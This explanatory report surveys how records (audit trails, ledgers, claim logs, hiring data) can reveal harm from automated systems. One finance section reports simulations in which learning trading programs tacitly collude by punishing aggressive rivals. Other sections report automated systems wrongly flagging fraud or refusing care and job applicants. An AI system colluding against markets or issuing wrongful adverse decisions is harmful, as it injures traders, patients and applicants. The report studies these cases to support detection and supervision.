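| Pay (Binns and colleagues) | The company's announcement and drivers' data | The same system before the change | Uber's median share up from 25 to 29 per cent | More drivers waiting for work |

Binns and colleagues knew which system set the pay, but had no comparison group unaffected by it. The petrol researchers had to guess which stations used the software, but they could compare stations that differed in both adoption and local competition, so any other explanation has to account for all of those comparisons. Wrong guesses are also a limited problem, because counting non-users as adopters usually makes the software's effect look smaller.

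The rent and battery studies both take their baseline from a model of what an independent firm would have done. Eschenbaum's battery model is easier to check, because he could rerun the actual auction and compare the resulting prices with the official ones, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim had to estimate how renters choose between buildings. Both studies also connect the pattern to a particular company's software. The petrol study links higher margins only to a type of software, so a regulator could not use it to choose which program to inspect. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software petrol stations use, which would also show whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program.

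## Order records and ledgers in finance

Investment firms in the European Union must state which person or algorithm was responsible for each trade they report. American supervisors don't receive this information, but they can follow individual orders from broker to exchange. Supervisors in both places can reconstruct much of what a trading program did without seeing its code.

### What supervisors receive

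An order is an instruction to buy or sell, and traders cancel many of their orders before anyone accepts them. An order audit trail follows each order from its creation until it trades, expires or the trader withdraws it. The main American example is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which covers shares and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report these details to it:

| Field | What it contains | What a supervisor can learn |
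|---|---|---|
| Customer identifier | An anonymous code for the customer | Which orders at different brokers came from the same trader |
| Order identifier | A code that links all reports about one order | The order's path from broker to exchange |
| Reporting firm | The broker or exchange that handled the order | Who passed the order to whom |
| Event | New order, transfer, change, cancellation or trade | How often the trader withdraws orders |
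| Time | Date and time, to the millisecond or finer | How quickly the trader reacts to others |
| Terms | Security, side (buy or sell), price, quantity and order type | What other traders could see at that moment |
| Execution | Price and quantity traded | The trader's position and profit |

The required fields include neither the reason for an order nor the algorithm that produced it. If one customer runs three programs from the same account, their orders arrive as a single stream.

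EU transaction reports cover only completed trades, and firms send them by the end of the next working day. Separate fields identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that carried it out. Each firm assigns its own codes to algorithms, and these must be unique and stay the same over time. Exchanges keep records of orders with the same codes and hand them over on request. A supervisor can therefore collect all of one algorithm's orders and trades at one firm. But two firms that bought the same program will give it different codes, and a code does not show whether the algorithm learns from data or follows fixed rules.

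This labelling also applies to trading that a person supervises. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, guidance from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, treats trading as algorithmic if a program sets any of an order's parameters by itself, even when people control the overall process.

### Who pays for the American audit trail

A trader can place misleading orders on one exchange and profit on another, which is one reason to combine records from all of them. FINRA (2026), which regulates American brokers, has long argued for a consolidated trail. But the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has cost far more to run than the $55.8 million or so a year that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated when it approved the plan in 2016. Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* reports that annual costs had passed $248 million by 2025, and that cuts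 brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

Some of the cuts limit later investigations. The SEC (2026) announced on 27 March that the operators could delete all data older than three years. The CAT has also stopped collecting personally identifiable information, so a supervisor has to ask the broker whom a customer code belongs to.

Funding for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has been in dispute for years. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding order but left the system running, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement, which splits the system's cost for each trade equally among the exchange and the brokers on the two sides, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The American Securities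 Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the replacement in the same court. The Cato Institute's *American Securities Association v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a brief filed in May, supports their challenge.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the consolidated audit trail (CAT) and fund it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* says that firms must keep reporting in the meantime and would report substantially the same information under the new rule. Brokers and their customers would probably still bear the cost, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. Any change would probably come in late 2027, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*.

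### Reconstructing the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues reconstructed the event from trades in the E-mini, a futures contract, then worth about $50,000, on the S&P 500 share index. For each trade between 3 and 6 May, they had the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second and a number giving the sequence of trades within that second. They also had an order number, the order type and a flag for the *aggressive* side, the one that accepted an offer already waiting in the market.

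Nothing in the data labelled the traders, so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They first looked for intermediaries, which buy and sell all day but hold little. An intermediary had to meet three conditions over 3 to 5 May:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on at least one day.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume.
- During the day, its position typically stayed within 0.5 per cent of its volume from where it finished.

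To count as an intermediary, an account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could end each day with a position of up to 500, and during the day its position could typically differ from that closing position by only 50. The researchers called the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers, about 189 of which were active on an average day. Accounts whose net purchases or sales for the day were at least 15 per cent of their volume were Fundamental Buyers or Fundamental Sellers, probably institutions investing for longer periods. Accounts that traded fewer than 10 contracts were Small Traders, and all others were Opportunistic Traders.

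Intermediaries kept their category on 6 May regardless of how they traded. If the researchers had classified them by their trading that day, an intermediary that built up a large position during the crash would have dropped out of the group, and the remaining ones would have looked steady by definition.

According to the American regulators' joint report, quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, the sequence began at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target rate was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster when others traded more. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

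The account records show why prices fell so far. In the minutes before the low, Fundamental Sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. The High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the rest and may have been selling shares elsewhere to offset the risk. Shortly before 2:45:28, the High Frequency Traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell significantly further. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting at that point, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the E-mini began to recover soon afterwards, although some individual shares kept falling.

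Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour as the market fell. The second-by-second relationship between prices and positions changed for Market Makers but not for High Frequency Traders. The High Frequency Traders' consistent behaviour did not make them a stabilising force. On the three ordinary days, they did 34 per cent of aggressive buying overall, but 58 per cent in the last 100 contracts before a price rise and 15 per cent in the first 100 after it. This fits a strategy of accepting slower traders' outdated offers just before those offers disappear.

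The cause of the crash remains in dispute. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In the published version, they make the narrower claim that these traders' pattern did not change, and they warn that the comparison does not establish a cause because prices and positions affect each other. The data company Nanex argued that the mutual fund's program never submitted orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

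The data that Kirilenko and colleagues used also lacked orders that never traded. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. His cancelled orders are therefore missing from the data, and how much they contributed to the crash is still contested.

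The flash crash shows how well investigators can reconstruct harm involving automated trading, but the mutual fund's program followed a fixed rule and did not learn. Nobody has yet published a comparable reconstruction for a learning system.

### Orders that the trader intends to cancel

Sarao's method is called *spoofing*. Suppose a share trades at about $10. A spoofer offers to sell 100 shares at $10.02, then places orders to buy 5,000 shares just below $10. Other traders see strong demand and raise their own bids until one of them pays $10.02. The spoofer cancels the buy orders within a fraction of a second, and may then do the same in the other direction.

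An order audit trail contains every step of spoofing. A screen would flag repeated cases in which a trader places large orders on one side of the market, makes a small trade on the other side, and quickly cancels the large orders. If the small trade were a sale of 100 shares, EU transaction reports would contain only that sale, so a European supervisor would need the exchange's order records to detect the pattern.

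American law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before it trades, but an honest trader can produce the same sequence of orders and cancellations. A market maker offers to buy and sell at the same time. If its sell order trades, it may cancel its buy orders because the price has moved, then place new ones a moment later. Because honest cancellations vastly outnumber spoofing, even a screen with a low false-positive rate would flag mostly honest traders.

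Repetition and lopsided order sizes strengthen the inference. In the first American criminal trial for spoofing, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia in 2015. According to the appeal court, about 36 per cent of his small orders on the Chicago exchange were filled, compared with fewer than 0.1 per cent of his large ones. Besides the order records, the prosecution had testimony from the programmer who built Coscia's software, who said Coscia had wanted the large orders to work as decoys.

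If a program learned by trial and error that large, short-lived orders are profitable, there might be no such witness. Its orders could match Coscia's even though nobody had asked for decoys. EU law partly avoids this problem because it also prohibits orders that are likely to give misleading signals, whatever the trader intended. For now, spoofing by learning systems is mainly a scenario that supervisors are preparing for. A-Team Insight describes a report by Britain's financial regulator that considers whether autonomous agents might spoof or collude, either by design or as a result of interacting with each other.

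### AI traders that hold back together

Traders with private information about an asset face a dilemma like that of sellers deciding whether to cut prices. If they all buy heavily when they know the asset is underpriced, its price rises quickly and they earn little. Each earns more when they all hold back, but any one of them could then earn even more by trading more aggressively.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put Q-learning programs, the same type used in the pricing simulations, in this position. In the main experiments, two programs received the asset's value and traded repeatedly alongside a market maker, uninformed "noise" traders and investors who responded only to price. The programs could not communicate, and each was trained to maximize its own profit. They still learned to restrain their trading, in two different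 ways.

When there was little noise and many investors responded only to price, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading. Each treated a large price movement as a sign of it and responded by trading aggressively itself. The researchers showed this by adding unexpected noise orders after the programs had finished learning. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of a program's usual trade had no effect. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all triggered a similar burst of aggressive trading, which was much weaker one period later. The programs earned about 10 per cent more than competing traders would. This extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs.

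When prices were noisier, the programs traded less aggressively because of a learning error. If an aggressive trade lost a lot of money through bad luck, the program rarely tried it again and so never discovered that such trades were profitable on average. Lucky trades did not cause the opposite error, because the program kept repeating them until its estimate of their profit came down. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made markets less liquid and prices less informative.

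The two mechanisms would leave different traces in order records. Under punishment, several accounts should ignore small price movements and then all trade heavily at the same time after any movement above a certain size. But honest traders also react together to large price movements, because those usually reflect news. In the simulation the researchers knew that the movement was only noise, whereas a supervisor would have to establish this for each episode. Bad learning would produce steady, cautious trading without bursts. A supervisor who doesn't know what the traders knew can't tell how boldly they should have traded, and so can't distinguish these programs from people who dislike risk.

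Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether traders punish a rival for competing harder. They copied a running market, forced one trader to trade more aggressively in the copy, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Their Q-learning traders had moved 86 per cent of the way from competition to a cartel, yet the rival never reacted, and the more aggressive trader gained 23 per cent of one period's competitive profit. A small language model trained against copies of itself earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would. It always ordered exactly the asset's value given in its prompt, even with no rival present.

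Such a habit could produce the same orders as a deliberate cartel. The test that distinguishes the two requires working copies of the programs, so order records aren't enough. As with pricing software, competition law may not apply to traders who never made an agreement, and Brown (2025) objects to calling their conduct collusion in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*.

All of this evidence comes from simulations, and not all simulated traders hold back from competing. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025), a market-making program trained to beat a competitor took much of the business by narrowing the gap between its buying and selling prices, which made trading cheaper for everyone else.

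### How closely supervisors can watch AI in markets

Supervisors know much more about which firms use AI than about its effects on trading. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), says that most respondents collected data on adoption, but monitoring was still at an early stage. Authorities used different definitions of AI, and only a few collected data on whether AI makes firms trade alike.

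Markets can cope with foolish traders as long as those traders make different mistakes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that traders who use the same model, or models trained on similar data, may all make the same mistake. To check for this, a supervisor would have to know which orders came from the same model. Neither the CAT nor the EU's algorithm codes contains that information.

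AI may not yet control much trading. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) found that EU firms mainly use it for internal tasks and give it limited autonomy. Supervisors are nevertheless tightening their checks. In February 2026, ESMA issued guidance on areas where national supervisors had diverged, including testing and controls on orders before they reach the market. The Dutch regulator AFM warned in April that AI trading systems could contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination. It told firms to focus on AI and on how they define an algorithm in this year's compulsory self-assessments, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026). Supervisors could use these self-assessments to identify which algorithm codes belong to learning systems, but they would be relying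 on the firms' own descriptions.

### Benford's law

AI can also cause financial harm outside markets, for example by approving false invoices or paying a supplier twice. The evidence would then be in a company's ledger. Auditors often begin with the first digits of the amounts, which in many sets of figures follow Benford's law:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Here P(d) is the share of amounts whose first digit is d. About 30.1 per cent should begin with 1, 17.6 per cent with 2, 9.7 per cent with 4 and 4.6 per cent with 9. Steady growth can produce this pattern, because an amount that starts at 100 has to double before its first digit changes to 2, while an amount of 900 needs to grow by only 11 per cent to reach 1,000. Growing amounts therefore spend more time beginning with 1 than with 9.

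Suppose a program pays claims below $5,000 automatically and sends larger ones to staff. Of 1,000 payments, 140 begin with 4, whereas Benford's law predicts 97. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.097 × 0.903), or about 9.4, so the count is 4.6 standard deviations above the prediction, which is unlikely to be chance. Claimants may have discovered the limit and started asking for $4,900, but a common surgery with a fixed price of $4,200 would produce the same excess.

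The test's error rates depend on the number of entries. With a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent, a check on the digit 4 would detect a true share of 14 per cent about 99 times in 100 if there were 1,000 payments, but about one time in three if there were 100 payments. Those figures assume that honest amounts follow the law exactly, which they rarely do. In a ledger with a million entries, an honest company would fail the test if 30.2 per cent of its amounts began with 1 instead of the expected 30.1.

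Real ledgers depart from Benford's law by much more than that. Debreceny and Gray (2010), in *Data Mining Journal Entries for Fraud Detection*, examined the books of 29 organisations, and the first digits differed from the law in all 29. It is unlikely that all of them were falsifying their accounts. Fixed fees, prices such as $4.99, minimum charges, and salaries within a narrow range can all make honest data depart from the law.

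### Testing journal entries

A journal entry records a transaction by adding an amount to one account and a matching amount to another. The PCAOB's auditing standard on fraud lists warning signs in such entries: seldom-used accounts, an author who doesn't normally make entries, a posting at the end of the period with little explanation, and round numbers. Auditors turn these signs into rules and examine the entries that match them.

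Many honest entries also trigger the rules for flagging suspicious ones. Accountants post most of their corrections at the end of a period, and estimates, such as the expected cost of a lawsuit, are usually round. A program that posts entries overnight could trigger every rule about unusual hours without doing any harm. Reliable error rates for these rules are scarce because companies seldom release their journals, and an auditor who finds nothing wrong with an entry can't be sure that it was honest.

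Machine learning can find unusual entries without a list of rules. In *Detection of Anomalies in Large Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017) used an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each entry and then tries to rebuild it. The network learns to rebuild common combinations of account, author and entry type well, so a large error marks an entry as unusual. They planted artificial anomalies in two companies' real journals and obtained F1 scores of 0.33 and 0.17. The F1 score combines the share of anomalies found with the share of flags that are correct. A detector that found every planted entry would get those scores if about 20 per cent and 9 per cent of its flags, respectively, were correct.

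Planted anomalies are also easier to count than real fraud, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the network would detect a careful fraudster. The network would rate the purchase of a subsidiary or a first sale in a new country as just as unusual as a false invoice.

Auditors use digit tests and journal-entry rules to detect fraud and error by people, and researchers have tested autoencoders for the same purpose. Using any of these methods to detect harm from AI remains a proposal, with no measured error rates. Autoencoders flag entries they reconstruct poorly, and they may find an AI system's mistakes harder to detect than a person's. If a program misclassifies the same type of payment 10,000 times, the wrong entry becomes common and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct it. The field that records who posted each entry could help more, because if it identifies the program's entries,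 an auditor can check samples of them and of the staff's entries against invoices.

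## Denials, debts and rejections in administrative records

Claim logs, benefit files and hiring databases record what an institution decided about each person. A harmful automated system may leave *outcome concentration* in these records, meaning more adverse outcomes than the baseline predicts in one period, in one group or for the same individuals. A burst of refusals suggests that nobody read the files. A gap between groups may mean that the system treats similar people differently, and people who are rejected everywhere they apply may be affected by the same flaw each time.

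### Refusals bunched in time

Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed. Three doctors accounted for about 264,000 of the refusals, and one of them for 121,000. If she had spent 320 hours in those two months on these claims alone, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. This limit is calculated from the number of refusals, so a batch upload or a misleading timestamp can't explain it. Former Cigna doctors said the figures were total refusals. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them and called the reporting biased and incomplete.

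Speed alone does not show that a refusal was wrong. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It then added the test to its automatic list, expecting to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Both policies took almost no time per claim, so an investigator could not tell from timing which one led to more mistakes. The former executive who led the creation of the list says it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

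Michigan has a count of the mistakes, which the Cigna records lack. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. It could determine that a claimant had committed fraud without any decision by staff, and the penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits. The number of people suspected of fraud rose about fivefold. Better software would also catch more fraud, so the increase did not prove that the system was making mistakes.

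The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first 22 months and concluded that 85 per cent of the 40,195 made by software alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The agency was judging its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate its errors. The difference between the two rates is a poor measure of what staff contributed, since the cases they handled may have been of a different type from those left to the software.

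### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has traditionally let doctors carry out most procedures without advance approval. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required such approval in six states for services that Medicare considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections in the spine. Private contractors use AI to review the requests, and a clinician must review every refusal. Under the payment rules of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a contractor may earn money for a refusal unless a resubmission or an appeal overturns it. Contractors with low quality scores lose only 5 to 10 per cent of their payments, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency.

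The Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) complained that Medicare had not released comprehensive data by June. Think Global Health asked the contractors for refusal rates, and two referred it to Medicare. Figures exist for some contractors, but they are hard to compare.

In Washington state, 47 per cent of decisions by the contractor Virtix Health up to 30 March were approvals, according to the advocacy outlet HEALTH CARE un-covered. The exact rate depends on what counts as a decision, because CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) also provides for partial approvals and dismissals. Leaving those out could not raise the rate above 50 per cent, because Virtix refused more requests than it approved, as EFF's records confirm.

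PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health approved about 62 per cent of requests in Texas on first submission and 84 per cent after physician review. On that reading, 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first succeeded later. *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, instead presents the same figures as a contrast between the AI model and human reviewers. Comparing Texas with Washington would require knowing whether Virtix's 47 per cent describes first or final decisions.

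Innovaccer, the contractor in Ohio, told Medicare before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was fully working. A high approval rate there in early 2026 would therefore not be evidence of how the AI performs.

Approval rates also leave out requests that nobody has answered. On 6 February Medicare told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. The Arizona contractor had not sent any decision letters when Medicare wrote to it on 27 February. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes these letters and one to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". The letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

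The refusal rates that other insurers must now publish are an imperfect baseline for WISeR. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* gives the 2025 rates as 12 per cent at private Medicare plans, 14 per cent at private Medicaid plans and 18 per cent at insurers on the public marketplaces. These rates cover all types of care that need approval, whereas Medicare chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so even an excellent reviewer might refuse a larger share of them.

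Later approval rates will be even harder to interpret because clinics with good records become exempt. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) puts the threshold for exemption at a 90 per cent approval rate on at least ten requests, but Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026), the contractor's notice, puts it at 80 per cent. Once those clinics stop applying, the overall approval rate should fall even if the contractor judges requests as before.

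Billing records avoid several of these problems because they show how many procedures patients received. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot's launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the other states, and the remaining WISeR services by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services outside the pilot, so a general decline in care in the WISeR states is an unlikely explanation.

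The comparison estimates the effect of the whole programme. It can't isolate the AI's contribution because no state introduced the same approval rules with human reviewers only. The decline also includes procedures that doctors never requested and some that they may have postponed past June, when the data end. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks. Neprash says the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

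### Comparing people at equal risk

Suppose two lenders each refuse 9 per cent of applicants from group A and 19 per cent from group B. At the first lender, 75 per cent of group A's applicants have a low risk of default, compared with 25 per cent of group B's. At the second, half of each group's applicants have a low risk.

| Applicants refused | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lender, all | 9% | 19% | 10 points |
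| First lender, low risk | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| First lender, high risk | 24% | 24% | 0 |
| Second lender, all | 9% | 19% | 10 points |
| Second lender, low risk | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| Second lender, high risk | 14% | 26% | 12 points |

The first lender treats applicants of equal risk alike, and its overall gap arises because a larger share of group B's applicants are high risk. The second lender refuses a larger share of group B's applicants at each level of risk. A regulator who saw only the overall refusal rates could not tell the two lenders apart.

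Totals can also hide a gap between groups. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. American regulators may investigate a hiring procedure if it selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all 1,746 positions, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

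But the rule applies to each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6 per cent failed it, or 10.6 per cent after correcting for the number of positions tested. About 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants went to positions that still failed after the correction. If the software had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have reached an employer with a recommendation.

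These results are enough to justify an investigation, but they do not compare applicants of equal ability, because Bommasani and colleagues could not measure ability. Only about 40 per cent of applicants reported their race, and the researchers excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. They expect these gaps to make them undercount the problem.

Analysts who compare people at equal risk often measure risk with the system's own score, which may itself be biased. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found such a bias in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), which examined commercial software that a hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on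 equally sick White patients, Black patients received lower scores than their health warranted.

Among patients who scored just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients. Black and White patients with equal scores went on to have similar costs. An analyst who compared enrolment at equal scores would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had diagnoses and test results. They calculated that ranking patients by health instead would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

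The same problem can affect newer systems. Pymetrics built each hiring model using at least 50 current employees as examples of good candidates. Its scores measured how closely an applicant's game play resembled that of existing staff, so anyone comparing applicants with equal scores would be assuming that this resemblance was the same as ability. The Stanford researcher Michelle Mello warned in an interview with KFF Health News that an insurer training software on its past decisions could teach it to repeat wrongful refusals.

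The analyst needs a measure of risk that the decision-maker did not produce and that covers the people who were turned down. A lender's repayment records do not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender could estimate this by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

### People whom every system rejects

A person who loses one job application can try elsewhere, unless the next employer's software makes the same mistake. If several systems fail people independently, the share whom all of them fail is the product of their failure rates:

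P(all fail) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, tested whether commercial systems that recognised speech, facial expressions and the mood of a text failed on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. On 2,000 voice recordings, the speech systems of three companies had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472, or 2.7 per cent, of the recordings. All three failed on 12.9 per cent, almost five times as many. Joint failures exceeded the rate expected from independent errors in all 11 datasets.

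Some recordings may be harder than others for every system. If a quarter of them were twice as hard as average and the rest correspondingly easier, the systems would all fail on about 5.9 per cent of recordings, even if nothing else connected their errors. Toups and colleagues estimate that for differences in difficulty to explain the joint failures across their datasets, about a quarter of the items would have to be some three and a half times as hard as average, which they consider extreme.

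In their study of skin images, difficulty explains more of the joint failure. Two AI models failed together at about the baseline rate on images that two dermatologists had both classified correctly. The excess joint failures occurred on images that the dermatologists had also got wrong. The dermatologists' errors coincided even more than the models' did, so joint failure is not specific to AI. However, the models' joint failures differed by skin colour. They were 8.2 percentage points above the baseline on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it on the lightest, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference.

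Better software may not help the people whom every system fails. When one of the commercial systems improved, items that both competitors had got wrong made up 27 per cent of those it could have improved on but, on average, only 10 per cent of its gains.

All of this evidence concerns test data, but Bommasani and colleagues followed real applicants from one employer to another. The pymetrics software advised against 41.8 per cent of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to consider those further. If the decisions were independent, about 3.1 per cent of people who applied for four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴), but 10 per cent were. Among people who applied for ten positions, the expected figure was about 0.02 per cent and the actual figure was 4 per cent.

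The result for four applications is more reliable than the result for ten because it rests on 35,712 people. Only 522 people applied exactly ten times, so 4 per cent of them is about 21 people. Using the average rejection rate is a simplification, since some positions were more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rate and still found a significant excess at every number of applications.

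Part of the cause was that applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days, so one bad session could affect a year of applications. At least 42 models were also used by more than one company, so a person rejected by one of these models at one company would fail at the others too, though few people applied to two companies with the same model.

Differences in ability could explain the remaining excess of joint rejections, because weak candidates fail more often whoever judges them. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Joint rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if the companies decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess may therefore be distinctive of hiring through a single software vendor. But the experiment's designers had made the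 applicants equally appealing, so employers had few differences in ability to agree on. Their decisions would look independent even if they all judged ability in the same way.

Replaying applications through other models is more informative. Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and each of the 939 people with usable results passed at least 52. Everyone was therefore suitable for some jobs, at least by the vendor's own standards. If they had applied to positions related to their real choices, they would have needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

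The vendor's models share data and methods, so this test can't show how a different company's software would have judged the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation that can show this. Employers in the simulation all use one language model, models from one company, or models picked at random, and they judge the same real résumés against the same job descriptions each time. Any change in the number of applicants rejected by every employer must therefore come from the software.

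Even a proven excess of joint rejections may not mean that more people are out of work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm, although sharing one changes which ten. The argument assumes that employers continue down their lists until they have filled every job, and someone whom the same software keeps ranking last is still harmed. By this argument, records of joint rejection are better evidence of who goes without work than of how many people do.

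### Reversals on appeal

In November 2023 the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over a program called nH Predict. It estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment, and that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed some claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed.

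The lawsuit alleges that patients win 90 per cent of appeals, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 refusals and win 180, and nobody would check the other 99,800. Jude Odu, a healthcare technology specialist interviewed for WLRN's *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*, took the 90 per cent to mean that the AI was doing a poor job, but that figure covers only the refusals that patients appealed.

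If *a* is the share of refusals that patients appeal and *r* the share of appeals that succeed, the share of all refusals that were wrong lies between these limits:

lowest = a × r

highest = a × r + (1 − a)

The lower limit assumes that every refusal without an appeal was correct, and the upper limit that every one was wrong.

| Case | Appealed | Reversed among appeals | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
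|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Private Medicare plans, 2014 to 2016 | 1% | 75% | 0.75% | 99.75% |
| Cigna's list, if 80% of appeals succeeded | 5% | 80% | 4% | 99% |
| Invented case with many appeals | 50% | 80% | 40% | 90% |

The figures for private Medicare plans come from a 2018 report by the health department's inspector general. DelBene's letter cites it as finding that 75 per cent of denied requests "were overturned on appeal", which a reader could easily take to mean 75 per cent of all refusals, not just those appealed. For Cigna, the company itself forecast that 5 per cent of people would appeal. The 80 per cent is a reversal rate from other insurance plans, which the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited in a letter to Cigna described by ProPublica. She reasoned that, if Cigna's rate was similar, its patients were paying for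 care that their insurance should have covered. Some patients surely were, but the figures are compatible with any error rate from 4 to 99 per cent.

These limits hold only if appeals are decided correctly. A clinic may win an appeal by sending a document that was missing the first time, in which case the original refusal may have been reasonable. Appeals can also fail when they should succeed. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, then rejected his appeal because he had no documented history of the deficiency, even though the test had confirmed it. An outside reviewer overturned that decision seven months after the test.

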